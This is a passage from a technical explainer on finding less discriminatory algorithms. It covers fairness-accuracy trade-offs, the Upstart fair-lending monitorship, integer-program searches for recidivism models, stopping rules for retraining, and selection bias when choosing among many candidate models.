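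The number of good models grows extremely fast with the tolerance. On the German data, raising the tolerance from half a point to two points increases the number of good models from about 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119. The researchers therefore advise companies to set the largest tolerance they can accept, and to be ready for accuracy to fall by that full amount, because in a large dataset nearly every possible good model is close to the limit. The logistic regression models they sampled lost much less accuracy, about 40% of the tolerance on the German data, 15% on the census data and 2% on the health data.

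However, the number of models overstates how far the gap can shrink. On the German data, the selection gap was already zero at a tolerance of half a point, so the models added at higher tolerances could not shrink it further. The number of people whose decision depends on the choice of model does keep growing as the tolerance rises. At a tolerance of two points, a random good model reversed 12% of decisions on the German data, 7% on the census data and 5% on the health data.

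The fairest model also spreads its reversals unevenly between women and men. At a tolerance of 0.4 points, where the German gap disappeared, it reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for random models. Women were the smaller group, so each reversal among them closed more of the gap.

These results show how far a gap could shrink without losing accuracy, which may be further than a developer can achieve in practice. Most of the 2^N models are arbitrary lists of decisions that no ordinary training procedure would produce. The search for the fairest model also relies partly on group membership to choose which decisions to reverse, so the resulting rule is group-aware. A company that must use a group-blind rule can shrink the gap less, sometimes far less, before accuracy falls.

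### Closing the whole gap in the credit example

With a single cut-off at 0.5, the bank with 1,000 applicants has a selection gap of 7.5 points. Reversing decisions in the 0.5 band does not change accuracy, so a group-aware rule can accept all 80 of B's applicants in that band but only 40 of A's 100. This brings both selection rates to 80% and keeps accuracy at 75.2%. In this example, the rule also happens to equalise the false negative rates, at 10.3%. The groups still differ in their false positive rates (54.5% in A and 66.7% in B) and in the share of accepted applicants who repay (81% in A and 65% in B).

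A group-blind cut-off can close the last 7.5 points of the selection gap only by accepting everyone, which lowers accuracy by 5.6 points and makes the model unnecessary. No other group-blind rule based on the bands closes the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. For example, the bank could keep accepting the 0.7 and 0.5 bands and turn away a random quarter of its safest applicants, who are mostly from A, but accuracy would then fall by 8.8 points.

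How the bank closes the gap also matters to applicants. Compared with the cut-off at 0.5, the group-aware rule refuses 60 more people in A, half of whom would have repaid, and approves no additional people in B. Starting from the cut-off at 0.7, the bank could instead close the gap by approving 70 more people in B, without refusing anyone it had approved before. Neither change affects accuracy.

### A threshold set by the base rates

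Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask how good a rule must be before every rule at least as good has some selection gap. They measure a rule's value to the firm by its utility:

utility = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

Here λ sets how much false positives count. If A has the higher base rate, a rule with no selection gap and at least the same utility exists only if the original rule's utility is at or below this threshold:

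threshold = 1 − m × (A's base rate − B's base rate)

The multiplier m is either the size of A divided by the number of qualified people or λ times the size of B divided by the number of unqualified people, whichever is smaller.

The proof starts from a perfect rule, which accepts exactly the qualified people and so has a selection gap equal to the difference in base rates. In the credit example that gap is 14.5 points. The bank could close it by rejecting 116 of A's good borrowers or by accepting 29 of B's bad ones. Each kind of error lowers utility by a fixed amount per point of gap closed, and m is the smaller amount. If λ is 1, accepting the 29 bad borrowers lowers utility less, and the threshold is 1 − 29/304, or about 0.905. The cut-off at 0.7 has a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 38%, so its utility is only about 0.43. In terms of accuracy, the threshold is 97.1%,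 while the bank's best rule reaches 75.2%.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that the threshold rarely matters in practice, since it constrains only rules that are already extremely good. A firm can't defend a disparity just by pointing out that its groups have different base rates. But the theorem assumes that a rule can depend on each person's true outcome. The rule behind the 0.905 figure makes only 29 mistakes, all of them chosen, and no lender could build it from credit records.

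With real features, the gap can shrink less before utility falls. If the bank knows only the four bands and each applicant's group, its best rule with no selection gap accepts the safest half of each group. The utility of that rule is about 0.41, just short of the 0.43 it would have to match. So the bank cannot use its own data to build the alternative that the theorem guarantees. This is consistent with the earlier change that left accuracy the same, because utility with λ at 1 differs from accuracy. There are fewer bad borrowers than good ones, so this measure counts each bad loan about 2.3 times as heavily as each missed good one, and changing decisions in the 0.5 band affects utility even though it doesn't affect accuracy.

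### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Even if a fairer rule exists, finding it may take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rule matches a given rule's utility but has a smaller selection gap is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

Their proof uses the older puzzle of whether some of the whole numbers on a list, such as 7, −3, 5 and −4, add up to zero. They turn each positive number into a block of applicants from one group and each negative number into a block from the other. The rule must treat everyone in a block alike. Accepting several blocks gives equal selection rates only if their numbers add up to zero, as 7, −3 and −4 do. A method that could always determine whether a fairer rule exists could therefore solve the puzzle.

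Reversing the decisions that reduce accuracy least first is a fast method when each person is decided separately, because every reversal within a group changes the selection gap by the same amount. Blocks make the problem difficult because they differ in size, and there may be no combination of them that changes the gap by exactly the amount required.

In practice, a firm rarely needs to find the smallest possible gap exactly. Laufer and colleagues show that an approximate method finds a fairer rule whenever the firm's gap exceeds the minimum by more than a chosen margin, such as 1%. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of applicants. So if a court ignored differences too small to matter, a firm could hardly argue that the search was computationally impossible. The guarantee assumes that the firm knows every applicant's true chance of being qualified, which it can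 only estimate.

### The frontier of group errors

The limits so far concern the selection gap. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) study the gap between two groups' error rates and which pairs of error rates a given set of features allows. One pair is better than another if neither group's error rate nor the gap is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs for which no better pair is achievable.

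The shape of the frontier depends on how the two groups' error rates compare under the rule that is best for each group. If each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule, the features are group-balanced. Moving along the frontier then always lowers one group's error rate and raises the other's. A proposal that raises both groups' error rates to narrow the gap can't be justified, since some other rule would be better on every count.

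If one group has the higher error rate even under the rule that minimizes its errors, the features are group-skewed. This may happen when records are less accurate for one group, as medical records may be for poorer patients. The frontier then has an extra stretch where both groups' error rates rise as the gap shrinks. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets and found one group-skewed and the other balanced.

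The credit example is group-skewed because the rules that minimise B's error rate, at 34%, give A an error rate of only 22.5%. To equalise the two rates with a group-blind rule, the bank would have to refuse about 48% of its safest applicants at random. This would raise A's error rate more than B's, because A has more of these applicants. Both rates would end up at about 42%, which closes the gap but makes decisions less accurate for both groups.

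Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, devised a statistical test of whether an existing rule is on the frontier. The achievable pairs of error rates form a shape with no dents, because a designer can choose at random between any two rules. The pairs that would improve on the existing rule also form a shape with no dents. If the rule is on the frontier, the two shapes at most touch, so a straight line can separate them. If they overlap, a better rule exists. The test estimates both shapes from a sample and checks whether the overlap is larger than chance would explain.

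A significant result means that some rule using the same features has error rates no higher for either group and is better in at least one respect. Liu and Molinari call this a less discriminatory alternative, although that term usually concerns selection rates. A better rule may exist even if the result isn't significant, because the sample may be too small to reveal it. Liu and Molinari also estimate how far a rule is from the fairest point on the frontier, which a bank could use to see how much both error rates would have to change to get there.

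### When a smaller gap makes people worse off

The frontier helps address the common objection that shrinking a gap can harm one group without helping the other. In the hiring example, the employer could hire anyone who passes the test, anyone who passes the work sample, or anyone who passes at least one of them.

| | Test | Either | Work sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, all applicants | 10 | 8 | 10 |
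| Error rate in A | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Error rate in B | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy gap | 25 points | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Qualified people rejected | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Unqualified people hired | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Hiring anyone who passes either the test or the work sample results in two fewer errors in A than hiring on the work sample alone, and the same number in B, but the accuracy gap is larger. An employer who simply minimised the gap would therefore use the work sample alone, and would reject the one qualified person in B who passes only the test.

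All three rules are on the frontier because these features are group-skewed. Even the best rules for B leave it with a 10% error rate, and hiring on either gives A a lower one. Moving from the test to hiring on either trades between the groups, raising A's error rate by 2.5 points and lowering B's by 20. Moving from there to the work sample is part of the extra stretch, where the gap shrinks only because decisions about A get worse.

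The objection is strong against that second step. Someone could still favour the step because they value equality for its own sake, and some people do. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of subjects sometimes chose a more equal division of money even though it made somebody worse off and nobody better off. But few people would want an employer to reject qualified applicants solely for the sake of equality.

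The objection is much weaker against the first step, because B gains far more than A loses. The gap is still a useful measure, since the 25-point gap reflected a serious problem with the test, but it would be a mistake to keep reducing it once further reductions help nobody. An employer can guard against this by looking at each group's error rates alongside the gap.

The employer may also have good reasons to choose the work sample that are unrelated to the gap. Hiring on either brings in 8 unqualified people, compared with 5 for the work sample alone. If a bad hire costs more than about 1.7 times what a good hire is worth, the work sample is the better rule for the employer. Hiring on either also selects 58 people. If there are only 50 jobs, the employer must turn some of them away, and the comparison depends on whom it picks.

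### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers have argued for years about whether reducing disparities generally makes models less accurate. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that it must. One theorem covers tasks where even the best rule makes some errors in a group. If a rule's error rates are equal across groups, its overall error rate can't be lower than the lowest achievable for that group.

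In the credit example, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 34%, compared with 24.8% for the most accurate rule. A group-aware rule can reach this limit exactly by deliberately making worse decisions about A until its error rate also rises to 34%. This would lower accuracy by 9.2 points without helping B. The theorem is correct about the accuracy gap, but the same bank can close its selection gap, or its gap in false negative rates, without losing any accuracy. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different gaps in mind.

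Than also argues that limited data produce disparities even when a perfect rule exists, because small groups are harder to learn about. That fits the evidence on variance, but the formal result is weaker. For any learning method, there is some dataset on which the expected ratio of the groups' error rates is at least 1/4, a condition that equal error rates also meet, since their ratio is 1. Another result is that a type of model too simple to describe one group will perform worse on that group however much data it gets, though a developer can respond by changing the type of model.

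*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests whether narrowing the gap between groups lowers accuracy in four practical settings. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of being jailed again. The city of San José had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect first. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth task was to pick 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded, using public data from DonorsChoose, an American site where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

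The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. They measured fairness by comparing groups' true positive rates, the share of those in need whom the programme would reach. Before any correction, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the worst disparity, in El Salvador, was around 250%. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group, keeping the total number selected fixed, and tested these cut-offs on later data. The disparities mostly disappeared, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

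None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. That is weak evidence on its own, because a test can easily miss a small loss, but the changes were also too small to matter much to these programmes. The loss might be small because, when the number of places is fixed, helping one more person from B means helping one fewer from A. If the person from B has a 58% chance of needing help and the person from A has a 62% chance, the swap loses only 0.04 of a correct selection on average. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists help limit the loss, because people in need are common on both sides of a high cut-off, so small adjustments are enough. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the features predict much less well for one group. They used group membership to set the cut-offs, so their results provide little evidence about what a group-blind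 rule could do.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that accuracy and fairness can improve together. They used 26 million American home sales to check how accurately local officials had valued the homes for tax. Officials tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. Adding facts about the property to simulated valuation models usually improved accuracy, and when it did, the tax also became fairer more than 99% of the time.

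These models predict prices rather than sort people into classes, and the gains came from new information rather than from a different boundary on the same data. The starting point was also poor, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues accept that a trade-off becomes inevitable if the most accurate model still serves one group worse and nothing can improve its predictions for that group. Theorems like Than's describe models at that point, which most models in use probably haven't reached.

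Shrinking the gap can still reduce accuracy substantially, and the loss varies a great deal between models. In one of Narla's eight evaluations, separate cut-offs reduced the selection gap by 96% to 97% for three models of the same data. The random forest lost 1.0 point of accuracy, logistic regression lost 14.8 and the third model, another combination of decision trees, lost 15.9. On data about medical spending the losses ran from 7.1 to 13.3 points, while on data about reoffending and on a set of census records they were 3.5 points or less. In one case accuracy rose slightly. Part of each loss occurs because the tool maximises balanced accuracy, rather than because it equalises the groups.

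## Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A developer who knows that a smaller gap is possible still has to find a model that has it, by building candidate models, discarding those that aren't accurate enough and comparing the gaps of the rest. The search can be as simple as running the same training program a hundred times, or it can require writing the whole problem as an optimisation that takes hours to solve.

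All the methods need the same preparation. After setting the reference model, tolerance and gap measure, the developer splits the held-out data into an evaluation set for choosing between candidates and a test set for measuring the chosen one. The developer also has to know or estimate each person's group, even if the model is group-blind, because the gap can't be measured otherwise.

### Retraining and keeping the best model

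The simplest search changes nothing about the model except chance:

1. Train the same type of model again, with a new random seed or on a random resample of the training cases.
2. Measure its accuracy on the evaluation set, and discard it if it falls outside the tolerance.
3. Measure its gap on the evaluation set.
4. Repeat, keep the model with the smallest gap, and measure that model on the test set.

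This takes almost no new code, and the chosen model can be group-blind, since the developer uses group membership only to compare finished models.

Laufer and colleagues tried this on Adult, a set of American census records often used to predict who earns over $50,000. They did not include the accuracy check in step 2. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions. They drew between 2 and 100 of these as candidates, kept the one with the smallest selection gap on the evaluation data, and measured it on the test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. With random forests, the average gap on the test data shrank as the number of candidates rose. The table compares the model chosen from 100 candidates with the average candidate. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

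| Model | What varied | Change in selection gap | Change in utility | Searches that found the candidate with the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |

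All four reductions in the gap are statistically significant. The forests improved in both fairness and utility, but the gain in utility was luck, because the procedure does not optimize for it. Logistic regression lost more utility than it gained in fairness, which is why the accuracy check matters.

The same search did not significantly reduce the gap on the German credit data, which covered far fewer people and had a small gap to begin with. Only 0.4% to 1.8% of searches found the candidate with the smallest test gap. Picking one of the 100 candidates at random would find it 1% of the time, so the evaluation set was almost no help in identifying the best one.

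Even with a large evaluation set, the returns from retraining fall quickly. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained three types of model thousands of times on each of three public datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, the standard deviation of the selection gap between white people and everyone else was between 1.0 and 2.1 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the smallest gap among 10 models will typically be 2.0 points below the average, compared with 3.3 points among 100 models and 4.2 among 1,000. The last 900 models therefore reduce the gap by less than one point, and noise in the evaluation set makes the real gain even smaller. If the initial gap is 20 points, changing only the random seed will leave most of it in place.

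### Varying the features, settings and type of model

Developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one. Black and colleagues suggest also comparing the versions' gaps at each decision in building the model, including what to predict, which features to use, how to fill in missing values and which settings to train with. The developer lists the options for each decision in advance, trains a model for each option or combination of options, and chooses among the accurate models as before.

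Some of these changes require little extra work. Software for tuning a model's settings already trains many versions and compares their accuracy, so it can easily compare their gaps too, and the extra computing is modest for the fairly simple models common in lending and hiring. Changing what the model predicts may not require new data either. Black and colleagues cite research on American tax audits, where predicting how much money an audit would recover, rather than whether there was fraud, reduced disparities. Collecting new features is more expensive, but it can pay for itself if it also makes the model more accurate.

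The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which change will help, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty features have over a billion possible subsets, so a developer would normally have to add or remove features a few at a time and might miss a good combination.

### The search at Upstart

Upstart is an American lending platform whose model uses unconventional information, such as applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that the educational data could lead to discrimination. They and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

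The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), measures disparity by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. The monitor looked for alternative models if the difference in approval rates was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90. If a lender approved 50% of white applicants, the ratio would be below 0.90 if it approved fewer than 45% of Black applicants. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. In 2022, women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but their ratios stayed above the threshold.

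According to Black and colleagues, the monitor then tried every subset of the model's features and tuned its settings. It judged the candidates by Upstart's performance measure, which combines predictions of default and early repayment. That measure is uncertain, so the monitor estimated a range in which the existing model's performance was likely to fall and counted any candidate within the range as performing equally well. Several candidates with smaller disparities met this standard.

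The work took most of two years, and Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to its later models rather than adopt an alternative to a model it no longer used. A developer can avoid this problem by searching for alternatives as part of each update.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not the tolerance. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The monitor was not persuaded, and warned that lenders might rarely or never adopt an alternative if it had to match the existing model's measured performance exactly.

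The warning is plausible because when a lender picks the candidate model with the highest measured performance, some of that model's lead is probably luck. Most of the other candidates will score lower even if they would do just as well on new applicants. But Upstart's worry is also partly justified. If a lender accepted a slightly worse model at each update and then used it as the next reference, the small losses could add up. Keeping the same performance standard from one update to the next would prevent this.

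According to a document Upstart published for investors, the company also proposed its own alternative and said it could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this. So the monitorship is good evidence that varying features and settings can produce promising candidate models at a working lender. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to borrowers, because Upstart never used the monitor's alternative.

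### Comparing types of model

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any of them. They call this a horizontal search, as opposed to a vertical search through the settings of one type. It involves only a handful of models, so they think it suits lenders with few resources.

Samad and colleagues apply Lee and Floridi's 2021 method to American mortgage records from the same year. The lender first decides how to measure what it cares about, such as access to credit and harm to minority borrowers. It then trains several types of model, looks for features that may stand in for race, and plots the models on these measures to see what it would give up by choosing each one. The researchers also compare models with and without race as a feature. They argue that gap measures are useful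 but not enough to judge an alternative, partly because past discrimination has shaped the mortgage records.

Hays and colleagues' averages show how much the type of model can matter:

| Prediction task | | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, New York, 2017 | Selection gap | 30.0 points | 19.2 points | 19.4 points |
| | Accuracy | 73.4% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
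| Employment, Alabama, 2018 | Selection gap | 7.3 points | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Income over $50,000 (Adult) | Selection gap | 9.8 points | 6.0 points | 10.9 points |
| | Accuracy | 82.4% | 81.8% | 82.1% |

Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. On the mortgage data, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees narrowed the gap by 10.6 points and raised accuracy by 4.6 points. The standard deviation of the gap across retrained logistic regressions was 2.1 points, so retraining would be very unlikely to narrow the gap as much. But boosted trees had the widest gap of the three model types on the income data, so a developer has to test each type on each task.

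The mortgage models predict whether a past application led to a loan, not whether the borrower repaid. A model can therefore be accurate by copying lenders' past decisions, including discriminatory ones. A selection gap can also shrink just because a model accepts fewer people. If two groups' acceptance rates fall from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%, the gap halves, but the first group is still twice as likely to be accepted. Developers should therefore look at the selection rates themselves, or at their ratio, as the Upstart monitor did.

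### Optimising for the gap directly

The methods described so far generate models without regard to the gap and then pick one. An optimiser can search for a small gap from the start, as Coston and colleagues' method does by reweighting the training cases.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed an exact version for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. Their method is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Laufer and colleagues describe it as working on a fixed dataset and limiting both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, point out that it can either find a less discriminatory model or show that none exists.

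*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* sets out a related program step by step, for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend:

1. List the weights each feature may have. In this study they were the whole numbers from 0 to 9, plus 25, 50 and 100.
2. Give each person i a variable zᵢ that is 1 if the model gets that person wrong and 0 if it gets them right.
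3. Limit the average of the zᵢ, so that the model's error is at most ε above the reference model's.
4. Add up the zᵢ within each group to get its false positive rate and false negative rate.
5. Find the weights that make the largest gap in either rate as small as possible.

A constraint ties each zᵢ to the model's score:

M × zᵢ ≥ m − (yᵢ × scoreᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the person reoffended and −1 if not, and a positive score means the model predicts reoffending. m is a small positive number and M is a large one. If the score has the wrong sign, the right-hand side is positive, so zᵢ has to be 1. A similar constraint makes zᵢ 0 when the prediction is right. With several groups, the largest gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so the program does not have to compare every pair of groups.

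The proof comes from how the solver searches. It divides the possible weights into sets and calculates how small the gap could be in each one. If that limit is no smaller than the smallest gap found so far, the solver can discard the whole set without examining every model in it. Suppose a bank's current model has a gap of 5 points, and the solver has shown that no allowed model has a gap below 4.8. Searching further among the allowed models could then reduce the gap by at most 0.2 points.

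A solver can prove that no equally accurate model has a smaller gap, which retraining can never do, but the proof applies only to the training data, the chosen features and the listed weights. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, so the solver may run out of time before it completes the proof. The analyst then has the best model found so far and a limit on how much smaller the gap could be.

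### The recidivism search

RisCanvi, the tool in the recidivism study, has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases, each with 43 features, and compared groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They first trained scoring systems for balanced accuracy, ignoring the gaps. They then searched for models with smaller gaps whose error was no more than 0.01 higher. Each search ran for two hours, and none reached a proven optimum.

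The search reduced the largest error-rate gap between any two groups to 5 points among 1,881 people released in 2019, whose records the researchers had not used in training. RisCanvi's largest gap for the same people was 15.0 points, in false negative rates.

Most of that improvement came from training a new model on more records rather than from the search. Before the search began, the new scoring systems already had average gaps of only 2.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates on the 2019 releases. Their gaps on the training data were much larger, at 30.1 and 15.7 points, but little of the optimiser's reduction in those gaps carried over to the 2019 releases. The test figures are imprecise because women make up under 4% of all the releases, or about 70 people in a test set of this size.

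The program also let the researchers require that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score, by allowing only weights of zero or more. A developer who picks from a batch of retrained models can check for this property but has no guarantee that any will have it.

### Building the aim into training

Larger models need methods that give up the proof. Pangia and colleagues use boosted trees with a single split each, so that each feature's contribution is easy to read. The splits divide each feature into ranges, such as bands of income. An optimiser then decides which neighbouring ranges to merge, so that the feature stays informative about repayment but reveals less about group membership. They measure both with a quantity called information value:

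information value = sum over ranges of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

For repayment, p is the share of defaulters who fall in a given range, and q is the share of everyone else who does. For group membership, p and q are the shares of each of the two groups that fall in the range. The value is zero if p and q are equal in every range.

Suppose a feature has two ranges, and the lower one contains 60% of group B and 40% of group A, but 52% of defaulters and 48% of other borrowers. The feature's information value is about 0.16 for predicting group and 0.006 for predicting default. By the usual rule of thumb, a value of 0.1 to 0.3 is moderately predictive and one below 0.02 is hardly predictive. Merging the ranges removes a fair amount of information about group and almost none about default. Pangia and colleagues report that their models often outperformed traditional fair lending models on simulated credit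 applications and on the COMPAS data. But because the method works on one feature at a time, it could miss features that reveal group membership only in combination.

Developers can also combine direct optimisation with retraining. Hays and colleagues retrained models with Fairlearn, which can limit the selection gap during training. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 73.3%. The standard deviation of the gap rose from 2.1 to 5.8 points, so a developer who retrains many times has a wider range of gaps to choose from.

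### Deciding when to stop

A developer can always train one more model, and some critics of these searches object that they might never end. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule that weighs the cost of another model against the reduction in the gap it is likely to bring:

expected gain = chance that the next model has a smaller gap × average reduction if it does

Suppose retraining produces gaps spread evenly between 4 and 14 points, and the best model so far has a gap of 5 points. The next model has a 10% chance of beating it, by half a point on average, so the expected gain is 0.05 points. If the firm values a one-point reduction at $10,000, that gain is worth $500. The firm should train another model if doing so costs less than $500, and otherwise stop.

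In practice the firm doesn't know how the gaps are spread, so the rule replaces both parts of the expected gain with upper limits. The average reduction can't be more than the whole of the best gap so far. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance of improvement is:

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the risk of error the firm accepts, such as 5%. At 5%, the limit is 44% after 10 models, 11% after 60, 7.4% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. The firm stops when the smallest gap found so far, multiplied by this limit, is at most the cost of a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point.

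The limits are cautious. After 100 models, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1% on average. The limit is higher because it has to allow for an unlucky run of models and hold throughout the search, so that the firm can check the results after each model and stop at any time.

With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that when the rule ends the search, the expected gain from another model is too small to justify the cost. Training several more models would then not justify the cost either, since each is expected to add no more than the one before. A firm willing to make more assumptions can stop sooner. For example, if models with very small gaps are at least as rare as those with slightly larger ones, the average reduction is at most half the best gap.

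### How the rule performed

Hays and colleagues could measure the true gains because, for each task and model type, they had trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 people. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, the gains were extremely small after fewer than 10 models.

The rule usually stopped tens of models after the ideal point, and later still with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. After 60 models with a best gap of 5 points, for example, it guarantees only that the next model's expected gain is below about 0.57 points, although the true gain is probably far smaller. The extra training hardly mattered in the experiments because each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

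When models are expensive, the search can cost more than removing the gap is worth, because the rule is based only on the next model, not the total cost. Suppose each model costs $500 to train and check, a one-point reduction is worth $10,000, and the smallest gap found stays at 4 points. Under the rule, the search would continue for about 770 models and cost $385,000, although removing the gap entirely would be worth only $40,000. A firm with costly models should also set a budget for the whole search.

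The 95% guarantee is also less secure than it sounds. It assumes that the amount by which the best model's measured gap understates its true gap does not shrink, on average, as the search goes on. In tests by Hays and colleagues, the rule's limits almost never failed when it used exact gaps. With gaps measured on samples, the limits failed more often than the permitted 5% in 10 of 18 combinations of data and training method, including 38% of the time for random forests on the employment data. Hays and colleagues attribute these failures to their artificial set-up, in which a limited pool of models stood in for all possible ones, and expect the assumption to hold in normal use. They may be right, but they have not yet shown this on real searches.

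The rule also covers only the procedure that produced the models. The developer can include several types of model or settings by choosing among them at random, but has to fix the procedure in advance, because adjusting the settings after seeing each result voids the guarantee. A firm that has retrained the same logistic regression a million times has shown only that the next retraining is unlikely to help. Hays and colleagues suggest that once the rule ends a search, the firm should work on other parts of the development process.

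### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has not settled on a type of model | Train a few types and compare them | A smaller gap that comes from accepting fewer people |
| The type is settled, but features and settings can change | Add the gap to the existing tuning process, then drop or replace features | Too many combinations to try them all |
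| Only the random seed or training sample can change | Retrain up to about 60 times, or until the stopping rule applies | Little to gain if the gap barely varies between runs |
| The model is a short scoring system, or someone needs proof that no better one exists | Use an integer program | A proof that covers only the training data and the listed weights |
| The gap remains large after these steps | Limit the gap during training, then retrain several times | Accuracy outside the tolerance |
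| Each training run is very expensive | Compare versions saved during one run, or move the cut-off | Saved versions that hardly differ |
| The evaluation set has few members of one group | Collect more cases before searching | Choosing a model by chance |

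## Checking the chosen model before it is used

The chosen model's gap looks smaller than the other candidates' gaps, but part of that difference is usually luck, so the developer should measure the gap again before anyone relies on it. The developer should also check whether the labels cover all applicants and which people will get a different decision.

### Why the best of many models looks better than it is

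If a model rejects 20% of group B's qualified people, the rate measured on an evaluation set with 200 qualified people from group B has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Suppose a developer compares 100 such models, all with a true gap of 10 points between the groups' false negative rates. Group A's sample is so large that its measured rate is almost exact, and any two models make different decisions for 10% of group B's qualified people. The models share much of their sampling error because they are tested on the same 200 people, but each also has some error of its own, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the developer picks the model with the smallest measured gap, that measurement will typically be about 4 points too low. The developer would report a gap of 6 points for a model no better than the others, and new applicants would face a gap of 10. With 1,000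 models, the smallest measured gap would be about 5 points too low.

If the models' true gaps differ as well, some of the improvement is real. When the true gaps and the errors both follow bell curves:

real improvement = measured improvement × variance of true gaps ÷ (variance of true gaps + variance of each model's own error)

If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the smallest measured gap among 100 models will typically be about 5 points below the average, but that model's true gap will be only about 2 points below it. With 2,000 qualified people from B instead of 200, almost 90% of the measured improvement would be real.

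### Training, evaluation and test data

The standard protection is to measure the chosen model on a test set that is separate from the training and evaluation sets. The test set gives an unbiased estimate only because it played no part in the choice. If the developer dislikes the result and chooses another model, the test set has become a second evaluation set, and the next result on it will probably look too good. A developer who expects to need several attempts should set aside several test sets.

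It helps to test on the most recent cases, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* did, because the model will also be used to make decisions about people who come later.

The test set also has to be large enough to measure the change in B's false negative rate precisely. If the old and new models disagree about 10% of B's qualified people, a developer with 200 of them in the test set can measure the change to within about 4.4 points either way, which is too imprecise to confirm an improvement of 2 points. Measuring it to within 2 points would require nearly 1,000 qualified people from B.

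### When no data are left untouched

Laufer and colleagues show what can go wrong when no data is held back for checking the model. They prove (Proposition 1) that if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no selection gap on another. For example, a rule can accept exactly the qualified people in the first dataset and everyone in the second, because each applicant's unique features identify them.

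If accuracy is measured on a lender's old records and the selection gap on people who applied later, a rule that memorises the old outcomes and gives every new applicant the same decision will score perfectly on both measures, though it is useless for new applicants. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives each person the label of the most similar past case, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data.

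Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured figures alone are not enough to decide which of two models is better, because the choice depends on how each is likely to perform on new people. For two models of the same type, figures from representative data are a reasonable guide to this. Comparing a simple model with a complex one takes more judgement, because the complex one is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data.

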